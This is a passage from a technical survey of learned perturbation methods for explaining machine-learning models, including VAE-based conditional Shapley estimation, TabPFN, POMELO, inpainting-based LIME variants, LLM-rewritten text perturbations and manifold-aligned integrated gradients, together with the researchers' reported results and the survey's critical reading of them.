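Conditional sampling is easy if the data contain enough exact matches. Frye and colleagues could use matching rows for a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features. With continuous features, exact matches hardly ever occur, so they trained a variational autoencoder to produce the missing values. It has the usual decoder, $p(x \mid c)$, and encoder, $q(c \mid x)$ (here the full encoder), plus a masked encoder, $r(c \mid x_S)$, which also returns a distribution over codes but receives only the values of the kept features. The researchers set the hidden features to −1,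 a value that never occurs in the data.

To fill in a missing price, one draws a code from the masked encoder and passes it to the decoder. The full encoder has no role at this stage. Averaging over all codes gives the sampler's distribution:

$$\hat p(x' \mid x_S) = \int p(x' \mid c)\; r(c \mid x_S)\, dc.$$

Training hides random groups of features and minimises

$$\ell = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(c \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid c)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c \mid x)\,\|\,r(c \mid x_S)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c \mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

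The first term is the reconstruction error of an ordinary VAE. The second is small when the masked encoder, given only the kept features, predicts the codes that the full encoder assigns to the complete row. In the example, nine in ten large houses are expensive, so the masked encoder minimises this term by covering the codes of expensive and cheap houses in that proportion. This is how the sampler learns the 10%. The third term is the ordinary VAE's penalty on the codes, weighted by $\beta$. The best $\beta$ in the experiments ranged from 0.05 for the abalone data to 1 for the census data and the handwritten digits.

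The design has a weakness when several features are missing. Given a code, the decoder draws each feature separately, so the code has to capture every relation between them. Frye and colleagues found that two latent dimensions worked best for the eight abalone features and 16 for the 784 pixels of a digit. They also let the masked encoder return a mixture of two normal distributions, but a single normal distribution did best on all four datasets. However, a single normal distribution that covers two separate clusters of codes also covers the empty space between them.

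### Predicting the average directly

Shapley values need only the average prediction, and a generator is a roundabout way to get it. Regression with squared error learns averages, so Frye and colleagues also trained a network $g$ to predict the model's output from the kept features alone. The target is the model's prediction for the complete row, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x_S))^2\big]$$

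over random rows and random groups of kept features. The best possible $g$ is the conditional value function.

The same expression can score any estimate $\hat v$ on held-out data, because it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - \hat v(S))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(v_{\text{cond}}(S) - \hat v(S))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - v_{\text{cond}}(S))^2\big].$$

The second part is the same for every method. It exists because the kept features don't fully determine the prediction. For large houses with a hidden price, the model that flags every mismatch returns 1 for one house in ten and 0 for the rest. An estimate of 0.1 has the minimum average squared error, 0.09. The marginal estimate of 0.5 has an error of 0.25, and the excess of 0.16 is the squared distance between the two estimates.

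Frye and colleagues reported these errors:

| Data | Marginal sampling | VAE | Direct network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

For the drug survey, the minimum error estimated from the matching rows was 0.0436. The VAE removed about half of marginal sampling's error above this minimum, and the direct network removed 97%. The direct network's error also varied less over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0002, compared with 0.0005 to 0.0009 for the VAE. It needed about a tenth as many model evaluations to reach the same precision, because it returns the average directly instead of samples to average.

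The direct network's task is easier than the VAE's, because the VAE has to learn how every hidden feature varies, including details that don't affect the model's output. Taufiq and colleagues still consider a direct network harder to train than the model it imitates, since it has to predict the output from any subset of the features.

The comparison between the VAE and the direct network is fair because both estimate the conditional value. Marginal sampling estimates a different value, so its column needs more careful reading. In the house example, 50% is the exact answer to the marginal question, but it scores badly because the measure takes the conditional answer as correct. Similarly, the warning in *shapr* that marginal Shapley values can mislead if features are highly dependent assumes that the user wants the conditional ones. The errors in the marginal column show how far apart the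 two definitions are on each dataset, but not which one makes a better explanation.

The generator's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the model being explained. A bank that compares five credit models trained on the same applicants can use one VAE for all of them, but would need to train a separate direct network for each. Frye and colleagues relied on this when they audited two census models with samples from a VAE. An analyst can also check the applicant records a generator completes against known constraints, while a direct network returns only a number.

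### A version for categories and many features

*Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2021) adapts a similar design, VAEAC, to tables that mix numbers and categories. Its decoder receives the kept features along with the code, and extra connections carry details from the masked encoder straight to the decoder. The code doesn't have to store an applicant's exact income, for example, when income is one of the kept features. For a categorical feature, the decoder outputs a probability for each category and draws one, so every value is valid. The combination of values may still be invalid, because VAEAC also draws the hidden features separately once it has the code and the kept features. VAEAC can also learn from rows with missing entries.

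The researchers tested it on artificial data for which they could compute the true conditional Shapley values. One test used two numerical and two categorical features, a linear model and 1,000 training rows. The table gives the average absolute error of the Shapley values at each level of correlation. The third method, conditional inference trees, groups similar training rows and samples from the matching group.

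| Correlation | Marginal sampling | Inference trees | VAEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.077 |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| 0.3 | 0.220 | 0.105 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.115 | 0.079 |
| 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.095 | 0.063 |

When the features are independent, the two rules define the same Shapley values. Marginal sampling needs no training, and a learned sampler would only add its own errors. VAEAC performs better once the correlation reaches 0.3.

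VAEAC's default training works poorly with many features because it hides each feature with probability one half. With 250 features, it almost never leaves fewer than 90 or more than 160 visible, while the Shapley formula gives every group size the same total weight. Shapley values for that many features can only be computed from a random selection of groups, so Olsen and colleagues drew 1,000 groups first and trained a second version of VAEAC on those alone. With 25,000 training rows, this cut the error from 0.69 to 0.15. A multivariate normal distribution fitted to the data, which has far fewer parameters, had an error of 0.17, and with 10,000 rows it was more accurate than both versions of VAEAC.

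These tests also showed a weakness in the error measure that Frye and colleagues used. With ten numerical features and 1,000 rows, the normal distribution scored slightly better than VAEAC on that measure, but its Shapley values were 33% less accurate. The measure is based on the error in $v(S)$ for each group, and these errors can cancel or add up when the Shapley formula combines the groups.

### A comparison that reversed the ranking

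In their later comparison, Olsen and colleagues tested about twenty methods on four public datasets. They included VAEAC and their own implementation of Frye and colleagues' direct network, as well as separate regressions, which train a new model for every group of kept features. The table lists the errors, which aren't comparable between rows.

| Data | Marginal sampling | VAEAC | Direct network | Best separate regression |
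|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.320 | 1.185 |
| Diabetes | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.154 | 0.126 |
| Red wine | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.071 |
| Census income | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.085 | 0.026 |

This time the autoencoder beat the direct network on every dataset. On the wine and census data, the direct network did worse than marginal sampling, even though the measure favours the conditional target.

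Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal. Frye and colleagues tuned their network's settings on each dataset, while Olsen and colleagues skipped tuning on the real data to save time. Both studies trained the direct network on groups of features drawn with Shapley weights. Frye and colleagues also scored it on groups drawn that way, but Olsen and colleagues counted every group equally in the score, which favours groups of about seven features when there are 14. Olsen and colleagues also built their wine and census models from decision trees, whose predictions jump, and a neural network tends to smooth over jumps. Three of Frye and colleagues' four models were neural networks.

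Olsen and colleagues also built an improved direct network. It hides features by coin toss and receives a marker for each hidden one, so it can distinguish a real zero from a missing value. Its error was lower on all four datasets, but on the census data it was 0.045, still higher than that of marginal sampling. A direct network can beat a generator but isn't guaranteed to, since it is sensitive to how it is trained.

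The separate regressions did best when they were the same type of model as the one being explained, such as random forests for the random forest that graded wine. But the census data have 14 features, which form 16,382 groups, each needing its own regression. Training that many boosted-tree models took 35 days of processor time, compared with five and a half days for VAEAC.

Explaining predictions with a generator is also slow because it requires many calls to the model. With eight features and 250 samples per group, explaining 250 predictions takes 15,875,000 calls. At one millisecond per call, that is more than four hours. The regressions in the same experiment needed only 1,000 calls, one for each training row. Olsen and colleagues recommend saving the generated samples when several models share the same data, which avoids repeating the sampling but not the calls.

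If the data follow a known family of distributions, a generator may be unnecessary. In simulations, methods that assumed the right family were usually the most accurate. Copula methods are less restrictive because a copula describes the dependence between features separately from each feature's distribution. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses copulas to estimate the same conditional value function for continuous features.

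### Estimates without training

The newest method, presented in Olsen and Christensen's *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), avoids both sampling and retraining by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples with known answers, plus new rows, and predicts the missing answers in one pass. To estimate $v(S)$, Olsen and Christensen delete the hidden columns from the training data, enter the predictions of the model being explained as the answers, and use TabPFN to predict the value at the applicant's kept features. They repeat this for every group of features.

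In a rerun of the 2023 comparison with the same data and models, TabPFN had the lowest error on the abalone and diabetes data. On the abalone data, its error was 3.3% lower than VAEAC's, and it took 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours, although VAEAC ran on a CPU and TabPFN on a GPU. On the census data, TabPFN's error was 0.029, close to VAEAC's 0.027.

TabPFN did less well on the wine data. Its best error was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for the random forests and 0.093 for VAEAC. The default version's error was about 0.145, no better than marginal sampling. Olsen and Christensen call TabPFN slightly worse than the tree-based regressions on the last two datasets, which understates the gap on wine. They attribute the shortfall to the jumps in the wine model's predictions.

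TabPFN also did badly when the researchers kept the full table as context and marked the hidden features of the new rows as missing. Its error on the abalone data was at least 5.8, compared with 1.14 when they deleted the hidden features' columns. They suspect that TabPFN's artificial training data rarely had whole columns missing.

This approach weakens the main argument for a generator. A direct network needs retraining for each new model, but TabPFN needs only that model's predictions for the training rows. However, users can inspect an autoencoder's samples, and the autoencoder was more accurate for the wine model.

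Generators are also still used for data other than ordinary tables. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark of Shapley explanations for data that vary over space and time, fills in hidden features with VAEAC and flow matching, a newer technique that learns to gradually turn random noise into data. The paper describes such samplers as staying near the data manifold but imperfect, because they depend on what they have learned or assumed about the data.

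## Learned perturbations for images and text

Early VAEs blurred photographs, which could change a classifier's decision. Newer generators produce sharp faces, fill gaps in photographs and write fluent sentences. However, when they change one region or word, they may change others to match, which makes it harder to tell what an explanation has tested.

### POMELO: redrawing the whole picture

LIME explains an image by covering random patches, which works poorly when the relevant feature spans many of them. Suppose a woman's blond hair fills 10 of the 65 patches in her portrait. LIME covers each patch with probability one half, so it hides all the hair in 1 sample out of 1,024 on average, or less than once in a run of 800. Some hair remains visible in nearly every sample, and the classifier may keep returning "blond".

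*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) instead uses a generator that redraws the whole portrait. Its samples should match the distribution of real data, be diverse enough to produce different predictions, and stay close to the input. These requirements conflict, because 800 copies of the original portrait would match the data and stay close to the input but have no diversity.

One of the two generators is a normalizing flow, a neural network built from invertible steps. It turns a portrait into a code, and running it in reverse recovers exactly the same portrait. This avoids the reconstruction errors of a VAE, but the code has to be as long as the image. Training makes the codes of real portraits follow a normal distribution.

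To perturb a portrait with code $c$, POMELO draws a random code $c^*$ from that distribution and mixes the two:

$$\tilde c = (1-\lambda)\odot c + \lambda\odot c^*$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in the code has its own mixing factor, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. On average, half of the new code comes from a randomly generated face, so the samples are only loosely local. If the numbers in $c$ and $c^*$ have variance 1, mixing reduces the variance to $2(0.5^2+0.3^2)=0.68$ in $\tilde c$. The mixed codes therefore lie closer to the centre of the distribution, where flows tend to generate smoother and more average faces.

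The other generator is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. POMELO first runs this process in the opposite direction, converting the portrait to noise in 50 steps. These steps involve no randomness, so retracing them would recover the portrait almost exactly. The changes enter on the way back, because each return step adds some fresh noise:

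$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is the network's current estimate of the clean picture, $\hat\epsilon$ is its estimate of the noise in $x_t$, and $\epsilon$ is the fresh noise. The numbers $\alpha_t$ set how much of the picture remains at step $t$. The amount of fresh noise, $\sigma_t$, is proportional to a setting $\eta$. At $\eta = 0$ the model reproduces the original portrait, and at $\eta = 1$ it adds as much noise as an ordinary diffusion model. Ademi and colleagues chose $\eta = 0.4$ by looking at samples.

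### From whole-image changes to patch scores

LIME's ones and zeros can't describe a sample in which every patch changes a little, so POMELO scores how much of each patch survives:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\lVert x_{[i]} - \tilde x_{[i]}\rVert_1}{\max_v \lVert x_{[i]} - v\rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels in patch $i$, and the denominator is the largest total change possible. An unchanged patch scores 1. If a patch has brightness 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the generator darkens it to 0.5, the change is 0.3 out of a possible 0.8, so the score is 0.625. POMELO then weights the samples by their similarity to the original and fits a linear surrogate that estimates the model's predicted probability from the scores. A large positive coefficient means the probability falls when that patch changes.

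The scores measure the size of a change but not its direction. Darkening the patch from 0.8 to 0.6 and lightening it to 1.0 both give a score of 0.75, though only darkening it might stop the hair from being blond. Averaging the two cases can make an important patch look less important.

The generator also changes features together if they tend to occur together. In an example from Ademi and colleagues, every blond celebrity in the dataset has blue eyes, so the generator would change hair and eyes together and the explanation would highlight both. They consider this useful for finding spurious correlations, and say that POMELO explains the model and the data distribution together. However, as with the bank's two income columns, samples that always change hair and eyes together can't show which of them the classifier uses.

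### The hair-colour test

Ademi and colleagues tested POMELO on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They trained a neural network to classify the people in the portraits as bald or as having blond, black, brown or grey hair. The network was 91% accurate, and they explained its predictions for 5,000 portraits. They also tested a third learned sampler, which uses diffusion to redraw only the missing patches.

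To check how closely the samples matched real data, the researchers passed them through a network trained on CelebA and measured the Mahalanobis distance between its internal activations for the samples and those for real portraits. This distance accounts for how much the activations normally vary.

| Images | Distance score |
|---|---|
| Flow | 398 |
| Real validation portraits | 413 |
| Diffusion | 415 |
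| Diffusion, missing patches only | 418 |
| Patches filled with their mean colour | 423 |
| Blurred patches | 496 |
| Grey patches | 611 |
| Photographs of other subjects (CIFAR-10) | 640 |
| Black patches | 717 |
| Gaussian noise | 1,388 |

The flow's samples scored as more typical than real portraits, possibly because their codes were shrunken. Filling patches with their mean colour scored only 10 points worse than real portraits. With 65 patches, each covers about 63 pixels, so mean fill does little more than pixelate the face. The learned samplers therefore have a large advantage over black and grey patches but a small one over mean colour, the default fill in the LIME package.

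Another problem with black patches was that they pushed the classifier towards "black hair", so an explanation that uses them partly measures how much black paint resembles black hair. The diffusion sampler produced the most varied predictions, with a diversity score of 1.48. Redrawing only the missing patches gave less variety because it rarely changed all the hair at once.

To measure overlap with human judgement, Ademi and colleagues compared each explanation with a hand-drawn mask of the hair. They divided the area the two shared by the area that at least one covered, and averaged the result over different cut-offs for what counts as important. The learned samplers scored higher than the plain fills, and the flow scored highest. According to the main text, the learned samplers also had higher precision, meaning that a smaller share of the highlighted area fell outside the hair. According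 to the appendix, their precision was about equal and their advantage was in recall, the share of the hair they highlighted. Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that overlap with the hair doesn't show how the classifier reached its decision.

To test stability, the researchers ran each method five times on each of 80 portraits and measured how far the explanations strayed from their average. Mean fill was about ten times more stable than the learned samplers, and blurring was about three times more stable. Black fill was the least stable. Part of the gap may be due to scale, because the formula doesn't adjust for the size of the coefficients. A fill that barely changes the prediction produces small coefficients, which can vary only a little.

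They also ran deletion tests, which replace the pixels that an explanation ranks highest with some fill and record how quickly the predicted probability drops. Much as Han and colleagues had found, each explanation did best when the test used the same fill as the explanation. Ademi and colleagues therefore hesitate to draw conclusions from these scores, and call for measures that don't favour a particular fill.

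### Inpainting a region at a time

Inpainting models fill in a missing part of a photograph to match its surroundings. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) introduced LIME-G, the first version of LIME to use one. They give an example of what can go wrong without inpainting. When LIME greyed out the background of a photograph of a freight car but left the car in place, the classifier's probability for "freight car" dropped from 0.832 to 0.003. Taken literally, this would mean that the classifier recognises freight cars by their background.

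To see how well different fills remove an object, Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs. A classifier that had identified 92.3% of the birds still identified 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after grey fill, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after random noise. Random noise, the least realistic fill, removed the most evidence, but inpainting did nearly as well without adding static that might affect the classifier in other ways.

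The inpainter failed at the reverse task. Given only the bird, it filled the background with feathers and beaks. This matters for LIME-G because LIME hides a random half of the patches, so many samples keep much of the object and hide much of the background. Replacing a patch of sky with feathers can make the sky seem unimportant, because the patch now contains features of the bird.

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) rebuilt the method with a newer inpainter, LaMa, which uses information from the whole picture to fill each hole. They named the result LILI. In their first example, a photograph of a band-aid, LILI ranked the band-aid as the most important patch. LIME did not do so with any of eight fixed fills, which included black and several kinds of average colour.

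LIME's patches rarely follow the edge of an object exactly, so a thin rim of the object remains outside the hole. In a photograph of three rose hips, LaMa used that rim to rebuild the fruit that LILI was meant to remove. LILI therefore enlarges every hole by a few pixels. With an extra 8 pixels, the rose hips disappeared and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

Enlarging the holes also removes the edges of neighbouring patches, even though the surrogate records those patches as present. The contents of a hole depend on which other patches are missing. A removed patch of grass may be filled with grass when its neighbours are visible and with something else when they aren't, but the surrogate records a zero in both cases.

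To measure realism, Lindl and colleagues compared 50,000 perturbed photographs with the 10,000 originals using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and covariances of a network's internal activations. Lower is better:

| Method | Fill | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LILI | LaMa inpainting | 6.7 |
| LIME | Mean colour of the patch | 30.5 |
| LIME-G | DeepFill inpainting | 56.5 |

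The older inpainter scored worse than plain colour, so a learned fill is not necessarily more realistic. A low distance also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. An inpainter that rebuilt every hidden object perfectly would score zero, but the explanation would contain no information. The measure should therefore accompany a check that the object has disappeared.

Each explanation was assessed by cropping the photograph to the area ranked most important and running the classifier on the crop. The score is lower, and therefore better, when the crop is smaller or the classifier's probability is higher. Across 100 photographs, it averaged −1.82 for LILI with holes enlarged by 3 pixels, −1.74 for the best version of LIME-G and −1.63 for LIME. Because the score is logarithmic, LILI's advantage over LIME corresponds to a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. This advantage is small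 compared with the variation between photographs, and LILI averaged only −1.69 with holes enlarged by 8 pixels.

LIME remained the most stable. Lindl and colleagues explained each photograph ten times and measured how well the rankings of the top ten patches agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME scored 0.89, LILI 0.85 and LIME-G 0.72. They suspect that the changing contents of the holes and the overlap between enlarged holes cause the difference.

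### Rewriting text instead of deleting words

Deleting "terrible" from "The film was terrible and too long" leaves "The film was and too long", which few people would write. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a large language model to fill the gap. The method chooses a set of words to replace, and the language model writes one new version that keeps every other word unchanged. An earlier method, LLiMe, lets the language model paraphrase the whole text. This can change the tone, grammar and vocabulary together, so a reader can't tell from the surrogate which change mattered.

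LIME-LLM uses 20 rewrites for each explanation. It prompts a language model to write ten with replacements that preserve the predicted label, such as "dreadful" for "terrible", and ten with replacements that push the text towards a different label, such as "wonderful". The second ten may not use synonyms of important words. LIME-LLM weights each rewrite by its similarity to the original, which is the average of a measure based on shared words and a measure based on meaning. It then fits a linear surrogate to the zeros and ones that record which words stayed.

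The surrogate's coefficients depend on the mix of instructions given to the language model, because the surrogate doesn't record which instruction produced each rewrite. Suppose the classifier gives the film review a 0.98 probability of being negative, and only the word "terrible" affects that probability. Replacing it with "dreadful" leaves the probability at 0.98, while "wonderful" lowers it to 0.02. The average drop is 0.48 if half the replacements are of each kind, and 0.72 if three quarters aim for the opposite label. The mix of instructions is therefore part of the perturbation distribution, as the choice of noise is for tabular data.

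The explanation can also depend on which words the language model treats as important, such as strong sentiment words. LIME-LLM preferentially replaces these when it rewrites a text to get the opposite label. If the classifier relies on an unexpected word, such as an actor's name, fewer rewrites may change it. A text with more than 20 words also has more coefficients than rewrites, so the rewrites alone can't determine them all.

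Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts that three classifiers had labelled correctly, covering film reviews (SST-2), hateful and offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). They compared the explanations with the words people had marked as reasons for each label. The score is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random rankings score 0.5.

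| Method | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The paper reports improvements over LIME of 34%, 87% and 135%, but the two larger figures come from dividing by LIME scores that are below chance. A method that learned nothing from ungrammatical samples would score about 0.5. LIME's score of 0.255 means that it ranked the marked words systematically low, and reversing its ranking would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598. Reversing it on the hateful posts would give 0.664, also above LIME-LLM. This pattern looks more like an error in the sign or class of the coefficients than an effect of the ungrammatical samples, which Mihaila and colleagues blame.

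SHAP and integrated gradients, a method that needs access to the model's internals, are better comparisons for LIME-LLM. With 50 texts per task, LIME-LLM led the better of the two by 0.016 to 0.054. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the highest-ranked words, integrated gradients did better than LIME-LLM on film reviews and slightly better on hateful posts.

The choice of language model made a difference of similar size. The results in the table use Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1, the score fell to 0.578 on film reviews and 0.550 on hateful posts, below integrated gradients on both. With Gemini 3 Flash, it rose to 0.659 on hateful posts but fell to 0.544 on ungrammatical sentences.

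It is also unclear who chose the reference answers. The main text says that people annotated the film reviews and the ungrammatical sentences, but the appendix describes two people verifying words that a language model had selected. If the appendix is right, part of the agreement may reflect which words language models tend to select. The hateful posts don't have this problem because their annotations came with the dataset. But LLiMe returned no valid explanation for 86% of those posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases, so its score on them is weak evidence about paraphrasing.

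### Gradients that point off the manifold

A gradient can also point off the data manifold, in directions where real data don't constrain the model. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of an explanation $E$ lies along the manifold:

$$\frac{\lVert \mathrm{proj}_{T_x} E\rVert}{\lVert E\rVert}$$

The tangent space $T_x$ contains the directions in which an image $x$ can change slightly and still look real, and $\mathrm{proj}_{T_x}E$ is the part of the explanation $E$ in those directions. The measure is 1 if $E$ lies entirely in $T_x$ and 0 if it is perpendicular to $T_x$.

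Nobody knows the exact manifold of real images, so Bordt and colleagues generated a dataset whose manifold is known. They trained a VAE with ten latent dimensions on handwritten digits and used its decoder to produce the images. Each image has exactly ten directions of variation out of 1,024, which can be computed from the decoder's derivatives. A random explanation would score about $\sqrt{10/1024}\approx 0.1$.

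The gradient of an ordinary digit classifier scored 0.31, which means that about 90% of the gradient's squared length points off the manifold (1 − 0.31² ≈ 0.90). Multiplying the gradient by the input raised the score to 0.40. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on inputs altered to mislead it, raised the plain gradient's score to 0.68. Bordt and colleagues prove that even a classifier that makes no errors can have gradients perpendicular to the manifold for nearly half of all inputs.

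They then showed people unlabeled pairs of explanations. People judged the part along the manifold more structured than the part perpendicular to it in 580 of 600 comparisons, and they never chose the perpendicular part. When the two explanations came from different methods, people chose the one with the larger share along the manifold 315 times and the other 143 times.

Bordt and colleagues point out that a random vector in the tangent space looks structured even though it has nothing to do with the classifier. They therefore treat alignment with the manifold as necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. Their evidence concerns appearance more than accuracy, and the abstract changed accordingly, from when explanations are "meaningful" in the 2022 version to when they are "perceptually-aligned" in the published version (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2023).

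### Integrated gradients

A gradient at a single point can miss a feature that matters. If a classifier is already certain, small changes hardly affect its output and all the slopes are close to zero. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a neutral input, called the baseline, and adding up the slopes on the way to the real one. The baseline $x'$ is usually a black image. For feature $i$ of the input $x$, the score is

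$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the image brightens from black to the original. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the two predictions.

The path from the baseline to the input need not be a straight line, and the scores depend on it, just as LIME's scores depend on the perturbation distribution. For the model $f = x_1x_2$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(2,3)$, each feature scores 3 along the straight line. If $x_1$ changes first, it scores 0 because the product stays at zero while $x_2$ is zero, and $x_2$ then scores 6. Both sets of scores sum to 6.

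A straight path can pass through regions where the slopes fluctuate, which adds noise to the scores. Guided integrated gradients reduces this noise by choosing the path step by step, changing the pixels with the smallest slopes first. But because it changes some pixels before their neighbours, the images along the path can look nothing like photographs.

### MA-GIG: a path through latent space

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, apply the same rule to the codes of a VAE. Their method, MA-GIG, works as follows:

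1. Encode the black baseline and the photograph.
2. Start from the baseline's code and decode it into a picture.
3. Compute how the prediction changes with each number in the code.
4. Pick the 5% of numbers with the smallest effect and move them part of the way to their values in the photograph's code.
5. Decode the new code and repeat, for 200 steps in total.
6. At each step, multiply the slope for every pixel by the change in that pixel, and add up the results.

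VAE-LIME and MA-GIG both draw samples from a decoder, but MA-GIG needs the classifier's gradients and follows one path instead of sampling a neighbourhood. MA-GIG's final scores are for pixels, so they show where changes to the image mattered to the classification, but not which pixels the decoder changed only because they tend to vary with others.

Kim and colleagues tested the method with three classifiers on general photographs (ImageNet), pets and flowers. Their main score, DiffID, adds pixels to a blank picture in order of importance and also removes them from the full one. It is the average probability during insertion minus the average during deletion. MA-GIG scored highest in eight of the nine combinations. The results for one classifier, ResNet18, separate the effect of the latent space from the effect of the guiding rule:

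| Path | ImageNet | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through pixels | 0.136 | 0.379 | 0.177 |
| Straight line through latent space | 0.133 | 0.360 | 0.170 |
| Guided path through pixels | 0.254 | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Guided path through latent space (MA-GIG) | 0.271 | 0.464 | 0.239 |

A straight line through latent space did slightly worse than one through pixels here and in all six remaining combinations, so a decoder alone doesn't improve the scores. On ImageNet, most of MA-GIG's gain comes from the guiding rule, while on pets the two changes helped only when combined.

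The evidence that MA-GIG keeps its path near real images is mixed. On ImageNet, 57% of the pictures on its path had features within the range of real photographs, compared with 40% for the guided pixel path. But the Mahalanobis distance, the same kind of measure as in the CelebA test, improved by only 0.33%. ResNet18 gave the class under explanation an average probability of about 5% along MA-GIG's path, compared with 3% along the guided pixel path, so it didn't recognise the object in most of the pictures on either path. This is partly unavoidable because both paths start from a black square.

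A VAE can't reproduce the photograph exactly, so MA-GIG replaces the final decoded picture on the path with the real photograph. The last step therefore restores all the detail that the decoder lost, and MA-GIG scores that step using the slopes at a single point. If the classifier relies on fine texture, the step may matter a great deal.

A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better explanations. Kim and colleagues compared four VAEs on ImageNet with ResNet18, and the one with the lowest error also had the lowest DiffID, 0.233 against 0.254 to 0.264 for the others. They suggest that training the VAE on the same kind of pictures as the classifier matters more. On the flower photographs, MA-GIG highlighted watermarks that often appear with certain species, which shows that the decoder can preserve a spurious cue.

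A decoder might also produce convincing shapes regardless of what the classifier does. To test this, Kim and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights and checked how consistently the explanations changed. MA-GIG scored 0.625, compared with 0.308 for guided integrated gradients and 0.073 for plain integrated gradients. Its explanations therefore depend on what the classifier has learned.

It is also possible to reduce the noise without a generator. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight path and change how each step divides the change in the prediction among the pixels. If $g_i$ is the slope for pixel $i$, its share is

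$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}.$$

A large $\tau$ spreads the credit evenly, so erratic slopes have little influence, but this also hides the differences between pixels. When the researchers altered the image slightly, the explanations from the next best method changed 47 times as much, on average, as those produced with $\tau = 3$. Scores based on the ranking of pixels were about the same as for the strongest alternative.

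Their results also cast doubt on the guiding rule. On six ImageNet classifiers and three measures, guided integrated gradients did worse than the plain version in 16 of 18 comparisons. Kim and colleagues had found a clear advantage for the guided version on ImageNet, but with three other, older classifiers. Myana and colleagues did not test MA-GIG, so it is unclear whether its gains extend to newer models.

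### Computing costs

The table shows how long each learned method and its plain counterpart take. The researchers used different hardware, so only the two times within a row are comparable.

| Method | Task | Plain method | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMELO with a flow | 1,000 samples | 2 s | 5 s |
| POMELO with diffusion | 1,000 samples | 2 s | 35 s |
| LIME-G | One explanation | 4 s | 9 s |
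| LILI | One explanation | 4 s | 12 s |
| MA-GIG | One explanation | 1 s | 5 s |
| LIME-LLM | One explanation | Not reported | 23 s |

LIME-LLM calls the language model once per explanation, with about 840 input tokens (short pieces of text) and about 1,800 output tokens. LLiMe made 3,550 calls for the same 150 texts and took 11 hours, or more than four minutes per text.

These times exclude training. Ademi and colleagues used an existing flow for faces but had to train the diffusion model themselves, and both models need training data similar to the classifier's. LILI, LIME-LLM and MA-GIG use ready-made generators, which avoids training but may introduce patterns from other data. For example, LILI explains a classifier of everyday objects, but its generator, LaMa, was trained on photographs of places and celebrities.

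POMELO's samples don't depend on the classifier or on how LIME divides the picture into patches, so one set can be reused for several classifiers or several levels of detail. Its sampling time also stays the same as the number of patches grows, whereas the time for plain fills increases. LIME-LLM's rewrites are harder to reuse because the prompt includes the predicted label, which may differ between classifiers.

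A fair comparison would also give the plain method as much time as diffusion. In the 35 seconds that diffusion needs for 1,000 portraits, a plain fill could produce about 17,500, ignoring the time needed to run the classifier. The extra samples would cut the random variation in the coefficients roughly fourfold, but they would not correct a systematic error, such as the tendency of black patches to make every portrait look black-haired.

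## Whether an explanation should describe the model or the data

Learned samplers cost more than random noise and don't always do better in tests. Many researchers prefer them anyway because of an argument with four premises:

1. An explanation should describe how the model behaves on the inputs it will meet.
2. Noise rarely produces such inputs.
3. Nothing controls how the model behaves on other inputs.
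4. A learned sampler produces inputs like those the model will meet.

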